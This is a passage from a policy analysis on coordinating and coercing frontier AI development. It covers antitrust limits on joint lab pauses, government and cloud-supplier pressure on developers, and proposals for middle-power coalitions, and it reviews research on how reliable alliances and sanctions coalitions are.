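Companies could make pledges harder to break by signing an agreement with penalties, but American antitrust law makes this risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts normally condemn an agreement to limit output without considering its justification, and that a joint pause could look like one.

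Felstead applies the law to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and other developers stop work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

| Arrangement | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
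| Each company signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, who can trigger pauses | Harder to judge, because one company's failed test stops another's work |
| The companies sign a joint agreement to pause | High, because a court may see an agreement to limit output |

The features that would make a pause effective, such as verification and penalties for leaving, would also help prove that the companies have an agreement. A court might not accept the defense that the pause makes everyone safer. In *National Society of Professional Engineers*, the Supreme Court rejected the claim that price competition between engineers would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, since the potential harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. But the companies could still face years of lawsuits and damages of three times the harm.

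Antitrust law thus makes it easier to punish a racing company by competing harder than by jointly withholding something it needs. A company is generally free to compete harder when a rival speeds up, and usually free to choose its customers. If OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to cut off Cursor, it would have hurt Cursor far more than losing one of them, but the agreement might have been an illegal boycott.

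Officials could issue guidance on when safety agreements are acceptable. Congress could also require developers to stop at certain capability thresholds, since obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. Felstead prefers a legal requirement but doesn't expect one soon. He opposes a general exemption because companies could use it as cover for ordinary collusion. In his November essay, Amodei asked for legislation with embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

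### When a government makes the threat

Governments can threaten developers with penalties that no competitor could impose. In February 2026 the US defence department demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that fire without human control. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave it until 27 February to agree. Otherwise he might cancel its contract, label it a risk to the military's supply chain, or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to comply.

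This was compellence, with a clear demand and a deadline. Anthropic still refused. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth applied the supply-chain label. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the deadline. Because the government had another supplier, it lost less by punishing Anthropic. The leading developers would all have had to insist on the same limits to deny it that alternative.

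The contract was worth at most $200 million, which Anthropic could afford to lose. The greater danger was Hegseth's declaration that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent computing power to Anthropic, are all military contractors. If the government had fully enforced this, it could have cut off most of Anthropic's compute without owning any data centres. Anthropic argued that the law covered only the contractors' work for the military, and the three cloud companies went on offering Claude to other customers. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation.

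### New owners and new suppliers

The cloud companies could threaten a developer themselves, but they have money at stake. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, so if they cut off its compute, they would lose a large customer and their shares in the company would fall in value. Google also builds competing models, and might accept that loss if it expected to gain much more. Anthropic uses several clouds, which protects it if one supplier cuts it off, but not if a government orders all of them to.

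OpenAI's vulnerability to a backer's withdrawal has changed several times. Musk, an early funder, left its board in 2018 and stopped making donations he had promised. The next year OpenAI took $1 billion from Microsoft, which became its only cloud provider. OpenAI then depended on an investor that also supplied its compute, rather than on a donor. In January 2025 Microsoft agreed to let OpenAI use other clouds, and that November OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. Microsoft could still hurt OpenAI by withdrawing, but it no longer controlled all of OpenAI's compute.

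When SpaceX bought Cursor, Cursor lost the trust of one supplier, OpenAI, but gained more support from another, SpaceX, which had its own models and the Colossus data centres. That support made OpenAI's cut-off easier to bear. A company that sells shares to the public, as Anthropic plans to, also becomes exposed to pressure from its new shareholders, who can't switch off its chips but can sell their shares if it pauses while its competitors continue.

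## Proposals for a coalition of middle powers

Most countries have no leading AI developer, but several make things that the leaders need. These middle powers have some influence in the world but little chance of catching the United States or China in AI. Two recent proposals would unite them to deter both countries. The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, from 2026, would start with a few European states and eventually put most advanced compute under international control. A 2025 plan by Amadori and colleagues relies mainly on trade penalties to keep anyone from building superintelligence.

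No such coalition exists. Middle powers have a loose network for sharing information about AI risks, whose members include the EU, Britain, Kenya, Japan and, nominally, the United States. But according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have agency?* (2026), the network is "not designed for political action".

### What middle powers can withhold

| Lever | Main holders | What one state could do alone |
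|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Netherlands | Stop selling and servicing ASML's machines |
| Chips and memory | Taiwan, South Korea | Cut off much of the supply, at great cost to itself |
| Materials | Japan | Withhold photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used to print circuits |
| Markets | EU, Japan and other rich economies | Very little, unless the EU counts as one state |
| Talent | Countries whose engineers work in American laboratories | Learn from them what is coming, but not order them home |
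| Nuclear arms | France, Britain | Make a threat that few would believe |

The first three levers could delay an AI project but probably not stop it. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), an earlier paper by Amadori's team, predicts that superpowers would develop domestic supply chains within a few years. A delay might still be valuable if it came just before a project reached a dangerous stage. But the chips already in data centres would keep working, and the supplier would lose some of its best customers. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, calls using this leverage "economically suicidal", though he thinks desperate governments might try it anyway.

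Lithography also gives uneven leverage to a coalition that wants to deter both superpowers. China already can't buy ASML's EUV machines, so withholding them would mainly hurt the United States and the Taiwanese plants that make its chips. The Dutch could still withhold older machines and repairs from China.

France and Britain could each make a nuclear threat without anyone else's approval, but *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* describes nuclear red lines as "hazy and terminal". The target couldn't be sure which actions would trigger a strike, and the country making the threat would have no milder punishment to try first. Britain also relies on the United States to maintain its missiles, so a British threat against Washington would be especially hard to believe.

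Market power depends on a coalition more than any other lever does. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* considers a "third stack", an alternative to American and Chinese AI that would use open-source models and a variety of hardware. It would be viable only if middle powers agreed on standards and pooled their purchasing power. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recommends binding agreements on public procurement, which would give suppliers in member countries guaranteed customers. The EU can already set rules for a very large market, but Leicht points out that it has repeatedly delayed enforcing its AI Act. He expects American developers to ask their government for help whenever a European rule becomes too burdensome.

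### The multi-sovereign strategy

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy extends MAIM to many states and adds a central institution, the International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR). The IOCCR would gather most of the chips used to train and run advanced AI into a few monitored sites, beginning with existing data centres. It would track new chips from the factory to these sites, and nobody could use more than a set amount of compute for AI research anywhere else. That limit would fall as algorithms became more efficient. Later, members would get back some of the compute to run approved systems, in shares that took account of population and need.

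A member that broke the rules would lose access first to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to compute. As a safeguard against the IOCCR failing to act or abusing its position, a minority of members, perhaps 30 per cent, could switch off chips remotely. As a last resort, any state with suitable missiles could act alone and attack a site to halt dangerous work.

The 30 per cent rule is a compromise between an embargo that every supplier has to join and sabotage that any one state can carry out. Suppose the coalition has ten members, each with an independent 0.4 chance of voting to stop a dangerous project and a 0.05 chance of mistakenly voting to stop a safe one.

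| Votes needed | Chance of stopping a dangerous project | The same, if two members never vote to stop it | Chance of stopping a safe project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.05 | Almost 0 |

With these invented numbers, the rule stops most dangerous projects, even after two members drop out, and rarely stops safe ones. It would work less well if members copied one another's votes. The separate right to launch missiles brings back some of the danger shown in the first row, because a single mistaken government could attack a safe project.

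None of this works unless the United States and China put their chips under the IOCCR. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that proposals for an international AI monopoly face some of the same obstacles as the Baruch Plan, the American offer of 1946 to put atomic energy under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected it partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. If the country leading in AI pooled its chips, it would have to trust the IOCCR from the first day, and the countries trailing it would worry that it had kept some back.

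The strategy is to put pressure on the leaders in the AI race. Europe's largest economies, or even just Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, would set up an open joint research centre and then invite countries such as Canada, Japan and South Korea to join, and eventually the United States and China. France and Britain would make their nuclear forces harder to destroy. The coalition would also try to persuade other governments that some kinds of AI development threaten everyone unless they take place in a common project.

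Finally, coalition members would announce in advance what might make them intervene. One threshold would be the use of AI to do a substantial share of AI research outside the common framework. Others would be deliberately vaguer, such as too little openness about how a country uses its compute. Responses would escalate much as they do in MAIM, from market restrictions to missile strikes.

It is hard to imagine France firing missiles at an American data centre. The author argues that this need not lead to nuclear war, since Ukraine has struck targets inside Russia without a nuclear response and France could retaliate against a nuclear attack. But Ukraine was already fighting a full-scale war with Russia, while France would be starting one with its most powerful ally. The United States could also punish France severely without using nuclear weapons. The author presents the strike as a last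 resort and is unsure whether the strategy as a whole would do more good than harm.

### Trade penalties in unison

Amadori and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence, not develop it jointly. Their agreement would put pressure on countries to accept inspections and limits like those that Scher and colleagues drafted. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. If an outsider went ahead with dangerous research, the penalties would rise in steps:

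1. stricter export controls;
2. targeted sanctions;
3. broad embargoes;
4. complete economic isolation.

In extreme cases, members could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to defend themselves.

The agreement would tie each penalty to a red line, so that all members would act together and the target could not easily single one out for retaliation. The allies had no such agreement in the pipeline dispute of 1982. But the threat would then depend on many governments, whereas under the multi-sovereign strategy a few could act if the rest hesitated.

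The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population. Until then, a country could sign without giving up much or provoking anyone. By a rough count, the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada would easily meet the economic threshold, but they have less than a tenth of the world's people. They would need India, or several other populous countries that may care more about cheap access to AI than about superintelligence.

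Amadori and colleagues expect the coalition to grow faster as it gets bigger, because staying out would become more damaging. Eventually one superpower might join to isolate the other. The researchers recognise that trade penalties might not be enough if a superpower expected to win the race soon, because it might accept years of economic isolation to win.

### Free riders and deserters

A country that stays out of the coalition still benefits if the coalition prevents a disaster. Suppose success is worth 100 to each of 20 states, each state gives up 5 by joining, and each new member raises the chance of success by two percentage points. If all 20 join, each gains 40 and gives up 5, for a net gain of 35. But a state that stays out while the other 19 join gains 38. Each state does better by staying out, but if they all stay out, they gain nothing.

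Trade restrictions on outsiders can make joining the better choice. If they lower an outsider's payoff by 6, to 32, a country does better as a member, with 35. But a superpower can then win over any member by offering slightly more than 3. It could buy off all 20 for little more than 60, though the coalition is worth 700 to them together. The later members would probably accept less, because being excluded from a shrinking coalition does less harm.

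A superpower wouldn't need to buy off that many countries. If the coalition depends on ASML's machines, an agreement with the Netherlands might be enough. The superpower could offer access to the best models, military protection or tariff relief. Chatham House describes countries that commit fully to one superpower's AI systems in return for guaranteed access, security and lower costs.

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* uses the term "Vassal's Wager" for a middle power's choice to ally with a country racing to build superintelligence. The wager can succeed only if that country builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it and avoids a major war. Even then, it might not respect its ally's sovereignty. Forethought also worries about what happens to middle powers after superintelligence arrives, but recommends that they secure access to the best AI and keep their factories and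 nuclear forces as bargaining power. Someone who thinks the race can't be stopped would probably find that more sensible than joining a coalition to stop it.

Leicht criticises the Amadori plan for having "no off-ramps and great rewards for defection", in countries whose politics differ widely. A critic made a similar point about American pressure on individual members. One of the plan's authors agreed that the first version had not dealt with this, and suggested very heavy penalties for leaving. In the example, a penalty of 10 would raise the necessary bribe from 3 to 13. But it would also make governments more reluctant to sign, and the remaining members would have to impose it on a country that now had a superpower's support.

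The same author thought the real remedy was to convince governments of the danger. Leaders who believe that even a successful American superintelligence would end their country's independence will be hard to bribe. MIRI's governance team similarly argues in *The Coalition* that states would work with their rivals if they took superintelligence as seriously as the Nazi threat. It points to China's Nationalists and Communists, who suspended their civil war to fight Japan, and to the many countries that fought Islamic State. In both cases, though, the enemy was already seizing territory. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, and many governments hope to profit from the research that may lead to it.

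MIRI also responds to the objection that cautious countries would slow down while careless ones raced ahead. It says an agreement can work without every country if its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. A coalition that includes the United States could plausibly meet that condition, but middle powers alone control only some of these resources. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) notes that even countries building "sovereign" AI under American programmes depend on chips, models and cloud infrastructure that come from the United States or remain under its control. The United States could therefore respond to an embargo with one of its own.

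### Who would protect the coalition?

Many of the most useful members also rely on the United States for their defence. Taiwan would need American help to resist a Chinese invasion, American troops are stationed in Japan and South Korea, and most European members would belong to NATO. Washington could threaten to withdraw this protection. Each government would then have to decide whether a future superintelligence was more dangerous than losing its main ally now, and Taiwan would almost certainly decide that losing its ally was worse.

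France has more freedom because it has its own nuclear weapons, but it could hardly protect East Asia well enough to replace the United States there. The coalition might therefore have to do without the East Asian makers of most AI chips. The Netherlands could still take part, but its opposition to the MATCH Act shows that it wants to decide for itself what ASML sells, which doesn't mean it would embargo an ally.

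Doubts about American protection could make coalition members bolder. The strategy cites American threats over Greenland as a precedent for coercion between allies. If governments already expect the United States to abandon them, they have less to lose by defying it. But those doubts could equally persuade a nervous government to make more concessions to keep American troops in place.

### Time to form a coalition

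The strategy's author thinks countries can cooperate quickly in an emergency, and gives the European Coal and Steel Community as an example. France proposed it in May 1950, six countries signed the treaty in April 1951, and it came into force in July 1952. That took 26 months, even though the countries wanted to join and had American support. The author estimates that better algorithms could make the same chips about ten times as useful each year. At that rate, they would become more than a hundred times as useful in 26 months, so a red line based on compute would need repeated revision before the first inspection.

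Even so, the author expects France to start applying pressure only after AI has begun to automate a substantial part of AI research. This would leave enough time if, as the author believes, the United States would need more than three to five years after reaching AGI to gain a decisive military advantage. If an intelligence recursion moved faster, the coalition might still be negotiating its rules when the United States gained that advantage. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht argues that middle powers underestimate the pace of AI progress, which would also delay their response.

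Amadori and colleagues also prefer to start early, when diplomacy and economic pressure might be enough. One of them doubts that governments would reach an agreement quickly enough to avoid ever using its penalties. On this view, embargoes could at least slow the superpowers' projects while the coalition prepared a more serious military threat. The delay would also give the superpowers time to prepare.

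Governments could begin with smaller steps. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) discusses early agreements against secrecy, such as a ban on putting data centres in bunkers or on submarines, or a system for tracking all AI chips. Middle powers could adopt such rules for their own territory and propose them to the United States and China without threatening either. They might also prefer to build up their own abilities first. *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* (Ward-Jackson and McBride, 2026) recommends "AI latency" for Europe, borrowing a term for countries that could build nuclear weapons fairly quickly but have not. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a joint project modelled on CERN and Airbus. Either approach could make Europe harder to coerce, but a successful joint project would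 also add a competitor to the race.

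## How often alliances and sanctions coalitions hold

A government thinking of joining a coalition of middle powers would want to know how often such coalitions hold. The 1982 pipeline dispute is a poor guide because it is famous for the way the allies fell out, and embargoes that members quietly keep attract less attention. Political scientists have tried to measure how often coalitions hold using two centuries of military alliances and most of a century of economic sanctions, but their results depend heavily on what they count.

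### Do allies keep their word?

Researchers usually measure alliance reliability by listing wars, finding out which of the countries involved had allies, and checking what the allies did. Early studies recorded only whether the allies joined the war. According to *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm 2023), a review for Norway's defence research establishment, Alan Sabrosky's 1980 study of the years 1816 to 1965 found that states honoured their alliances in 27 per cent of cases, while Randolph Siverson and Joel King found 23 per cent.

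Leeds, Long and Mitchell argued in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000) that researchers should first check what each ally had promised. Many treaties only require members to consult or stay neutral, and a defence treaty may cover only certain enemies or regions. They counted a case only when a war had triggered a specific promise, and found that allies kept their word 74.5 per cent of the time between 1816 and 1944. In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Leeds found about the same rate using new data.

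Japan, for example, broke no promise when it stayed out of Germany's 1941 invasion of the Soviet Union. The Tripartite Pact promised help to a member that was attacked, and Germany was the attacker. Japan's decision looks like a failure of the alliance only if alliances are judged solely by who joined whom.

*Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) used similar rules but extended the period to 2003. It found that states kept 50 per cent of their promises across all types of alliance and, according to Storm, 41 per cent in defence pacts. Storm counts 59 cases before 1945 and 43 afterwards. The percentages imply that states kept about 36 of the 59 promises in the earlier period (61 per cent) and only six of the 43 in the later one (14 per cent).

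The latest estimate, from Chiba, Johnson and Leeds's *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (2025), is higher. After trying several coding rules, they concluded that states fulfilled about two-thirds of alliance commitments triggered by war. They also found lower reliability after 1945, especially in alliances with many members, but traced that result to a small number of closely related cases.

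| Study | Period | Test | Promises kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabrosky | 1816–1965 | Did the ally join the war? | 27% |
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1944 | Did it do what the treaty required? | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | Did it do what the treaty required? | 50% |
| Chiba and colleagues | About 200 years | Several versions | About two-thirds |

The rules make the United States look especially unreliable. In Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data, it has not honoured a single alliance since 1945. Storm checked the American cases and thought only five tested a promise to defend another country. Two of those come from the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador. The United States had promised to defend both countries, so it could not have fought for one without fighting the other.

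Two more are the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954–55 and 1958. An ally counts as taking part in a war only if it sends at least 1,000 troops or loses 100 people in battle, so arms deliveries and shows of force don't qualify even if they end the crisis. Most American treaties are also vaguer than the coding implies. They oblige each party to act "in accordance with its constitutional processes", which leaves open whether it has to fight.

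### Strong alliances are seldom tested

Only 19 per cent of the defence alliances active between 1945 and 2003 faced a war that counts as a test under these rules, compared with 53 per cent in the earlier period. NATO is not among the tested alliances. It invoked its mutual defence clause after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but that episode doesn't count because the attackers weren't a state.

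If rivals avoid attacking countries with dependable allies, the alliances that do face a war will be worse than average. Suppose there are 100 alliances. In 80 of them the allies would keep their word with a chance of 0.9, and in the other 20 with a chance of 0.3. Rivals can roughly tell which are which, so they attack four of the firm alliances and ten of the doubtful ones. The expected number of promises kept is

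4 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.3 = 6.6

out of 14, or 47 per cent. The average for all 100 alliances is 78 per cent. A rate of about 50 per cent in the data is therefore compatible with allies who are much more dependable than that.

The bias may be smaller than this example suggests. In *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation*, Johnson and Wolford studied disputes that challengers started with members of defensive alliances. They treated recent shifts in military strength as a sign that an ally had become less dependable. Unreliable alliances deterred fewer disputes, but the disputes their members faced were less likely to escalate, perhaps because a country that doubts its ally prefers to make concessions. The reliability studies count only wars, so they may also miss many of the worst alliances.

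Countries in peaceful regions rarely have to call on their allies, so their alliances are rarely broken. An alliance may therefore have a clean record only because little was asked of its members. Nieman and Gibler think this explains why democracies look like better allies than dictatorships.

### Do defence pacts prevent attacks?

An ally's reliability matters for deterrence only if it changes what a potential attacker does. *Study shows that defensive military alliances enhance peace* (2011), a press release, summarises research by Jesse Johnson and Ashley Leeds on defence pacts from 1816 to 2001. Countries with such pacts were less likely to be attacked and no more likely to attack others.

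According to Rice University's *Allies' military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (2015), a later study by the same two researchers and Ahra Wu found that states whose alliances required close military coordination in peacetime were 23 per cent less likely to become the target of a military dispute than those whose alliances required little. Having similar foreign policies also mattered more when the ally was militarily weak.

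Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers (2015), in *Do Alliances Really Deter*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared deterrence theory with a "steps-to-war" theory, in which alliances frighten rivals and make conflict more likely (Chicago Policy Review, *Do Alliances Actually Make States More Secure?*, 2015). They looked at ten-year periods, checked whether a state formed an alliance in the fifth year, and compared the number of conflicts before and after. New alliances tended to precede more disputes and wars before 1945, but after 1945 they preceded fewer disputes and no fewer wars.

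States look for allies when they expect trouble, so comparing the years before and after a pact can mislead. Suppose a country has a 5 per cent chance of being attacked over five years, and a newly hostile neighbour is about to raise that to 20 per cent. The country signs a pact, which cuts the risk to 10 per cent. The comparison shows the risk doubling, although the pact has halved it. Kenwick and his colleagues tried to correct for this, but admitted that they had not fully solved the problem and could not show that alliances caused the conflicts.

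The same bias should make pacts look worse in Johnson and Leeds's data, yet they still found fewer attacks, which makes their result harder to dismiss. However, the data could also be biased in the other direction if countries that can attract allies are already harder to attack.

Leeds and Johnson (2017), in *Theory, data, and deterrence*, replied that their finding held under many of the changes Kenwick and colleagues had made. They thought the one change that reversed it might suit a test of the steps-to-war theory but did not suit a test of deterrence. They also pointed out that both theories could be partly right.

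Morrow used a mathematical model in *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?* to work out when alliances should deter and when they should provoke. He concluded that researchers on both sides of the debate had included cases that could not distinguish between the two theories. When he reanalysed their data, alliances seemed to provoke only where the countries in a potential conflict had no recent history of conflict or alliances, and to deter where they did. One possible reason is that a first alliance can turn a neutral country into an enemy, while a later one mainly affects an existing enemy's estimate of its chances. Morrow calls his evidence only suggestive. The evidence for deterrence looks strongest for disputes since 1945, which Kenwick and colleagues also found that alliances reduced, and weaker for wars.

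### Why more partners may weaken sanctions

Sanctions coalitions have been harder to explain. One would expect a target to suffer more, and so concede more, when more countries join. Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, analysed 110 cases between 1914 and 1990. He measured success by how far the target met the public demand, on a four-point scale from failure to complete success. Most states that imposed sanctions got no help at all:

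| Cooperation from other states | Cases | Share of target's trade that was with the sanctioning states |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 18% |
| Minor | 24 | 20% |
| Modest | 15 | 38% |
| Significant | 10 | 56% |

Wider coalitions thus controlled much more of the target's trade. But cooperation helped only when an international organisation supported the sanctions; without that support, more cooperation was associated with less success.

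Drezner found that cooperation was no more common in disputes over territory or disputes between hostile countries. This suggests that wider coalitions didn't do worse because states find partners mainly in the hardest disputes, where any sanction would probably fail. Smuggling didn't explain the result either, because targets of wider coalitions did suffer higher costs. He concluded that the main problem was backsliding, in which governments join and later change their minds. A target that expects this has good reason to wait for the coalition to weaken.

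The American grain embargo after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan followed this pattern. Eight days after President Carter announced it, Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community promised to limit their sales. A few days later the Soviet Union offered Argentina 25 per cent above the market price, and Argentina dropped out. Australia and then Canada increased their sales too, and in 1980 the Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes of grain.

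An organisation can prevent this without punishing anyone. It can compensate members that lose trade, as Jordan and Turkey were compensated during the sanctions on Iraq. Its regular meetings reassure each government that the others are still taking part. A minister under pressure from exporters can also cite the country's obligations to the organisation. In 1993–94 Japan was reluctant to impose sanctions on North Korea without United Nations support, partly because its political parties had embarrassing financial links with Koreans in Japan.

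Drezner's estimates have two limitations. First, an organisation supported the sanctions in only 24 cases, and its effect on the value of cooperation was statistically significant for the size of the target's concessions but narrowly missed significance for success. Second, his calculation holds the target's costs constant, while one of the main reasons to recruit partners is to raise those costs. In his results, one step up the cooperation scale lowers the success score by 0.56, and each extra 1 per cent of the target's national product lost to sanctions raises it by 0.185. A new partner that moved the coalition up one step would therefore have to cost the target about another 3 per cent of its national product (0.56 / 0.185) to offset the lower score. A supplier as important as ASML might well add that much, but a country that joined mainly to show support would not.

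Later research supports Drezner's claim that international institutions help sanctions coalitions succeed, but casts doubt on his claim that partners without an institution do harm. Bapat and Morgan (2009) used a newer dataset, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES), and found that multilateral sanctions worked more often than unilateral ones. How much the coalition helped depended on the number of issues in dispute and on whether an international institution took part. In *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013) varied the statistical model and found that institutions and severe costs to the target consistently mattered.

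### Threats that work disappear from the data

Researchers created TIES partly because older studies concentrated on sanctions that governments had imposed. A target that gives in to a threat may never be sanctioned, so governments end up imposing sanctions mostly on targets that had already decided they could bear them.

This can even make a strong coalition look weaker than a single state. Suppose each makes 100 threats and carries out every one that fails:

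| | Coalition | Single state |
|---|---|---|
| Targets that yield to the threat | 60 | 30 |
| Targets that face sanctions | 40 | 70 |
| Of these, targets that then yield | 8 | 21 |
| Success rate of imposed sanctions | 20% | 30% |
| Success rate of all threats | 68% | 51% |

In this hypothetical example, the coalition gets its way more often than the single state, but a study of only imposed sanctions would make the single state look more successful. Bapat and colleagues did find clear differences between the results for threats and those for imposed sanctions, as one would expect if the easier targets give way before sanctions are imposed.

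Counting threats solves only part of the problem. Governments often make threats in private or leave rivals to infer them, and a rival that holds back may never have planned to act. Nobody can tell from a dataset how many export controls the United States would have adopted if China had not dominated rare earths.

### From military pacts to export controls

These studies are little help in predicting how long a particular chip-control coalition will last, and it would be a mistake to use 50 or 75 per cent as each supplier's reliability in the earlier three-supplier example. The alliance studies measure whether states keep written promises when war comes. CoCom had no treaty, and the deal that the Netherlands and Japan made with the United States in 2023 was informal. Storm notes that researchers usually expect formal alliances to be more credible than looser alignments, because members give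 up some freedom to join and risk their reputations if they break their word. That is a reason to expect less from export-control groups. The data also leave out cooperation that no treaty promises, such as the French and Russian hostility to Britain that Tirpitz relied on.

Export controls also fail differently from defence pacts. A pact may go untested for decades and then require one huge decision, whereas an export-control group requires smaller sacrifices every month. Its members can also comply in part, as the Dutch did when they banned exports of ASML's most advanced machines but still allowed sales of older ones. Storm suggests measuring allies' reliability by degrees, which would suit export controls much better than classing commitments as "kept" or "broken".

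The sanctions research is closer to the problem, because countries backslide on sanctions out of the same temptation to sell. But Drezner's measure of success requires a public demand that the target can meet. Controls meant only to keep China short of chips make no such demand, so they could succeed without producing a concession to record. Grain is also much easier to replace than lithography machines. Argentina could take over American grain sales within months, while only ASML makes EUV machines.

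Drezner's explanation of why institutions help is probably the most useful finding for chip controls. He doubts that coalitions can rely on punishing deserters, because punishment looks less attractive after they desert. In 1982, for example, the United States reduced its penalties as more European firms shipped pipeline equipment. The MATCH Act tries to prevent a similar retreat by writing the penalty into law. Drezner's results support compensating allies for lost sales and holding regular meetings where they can check that the others are also refusing to sell.
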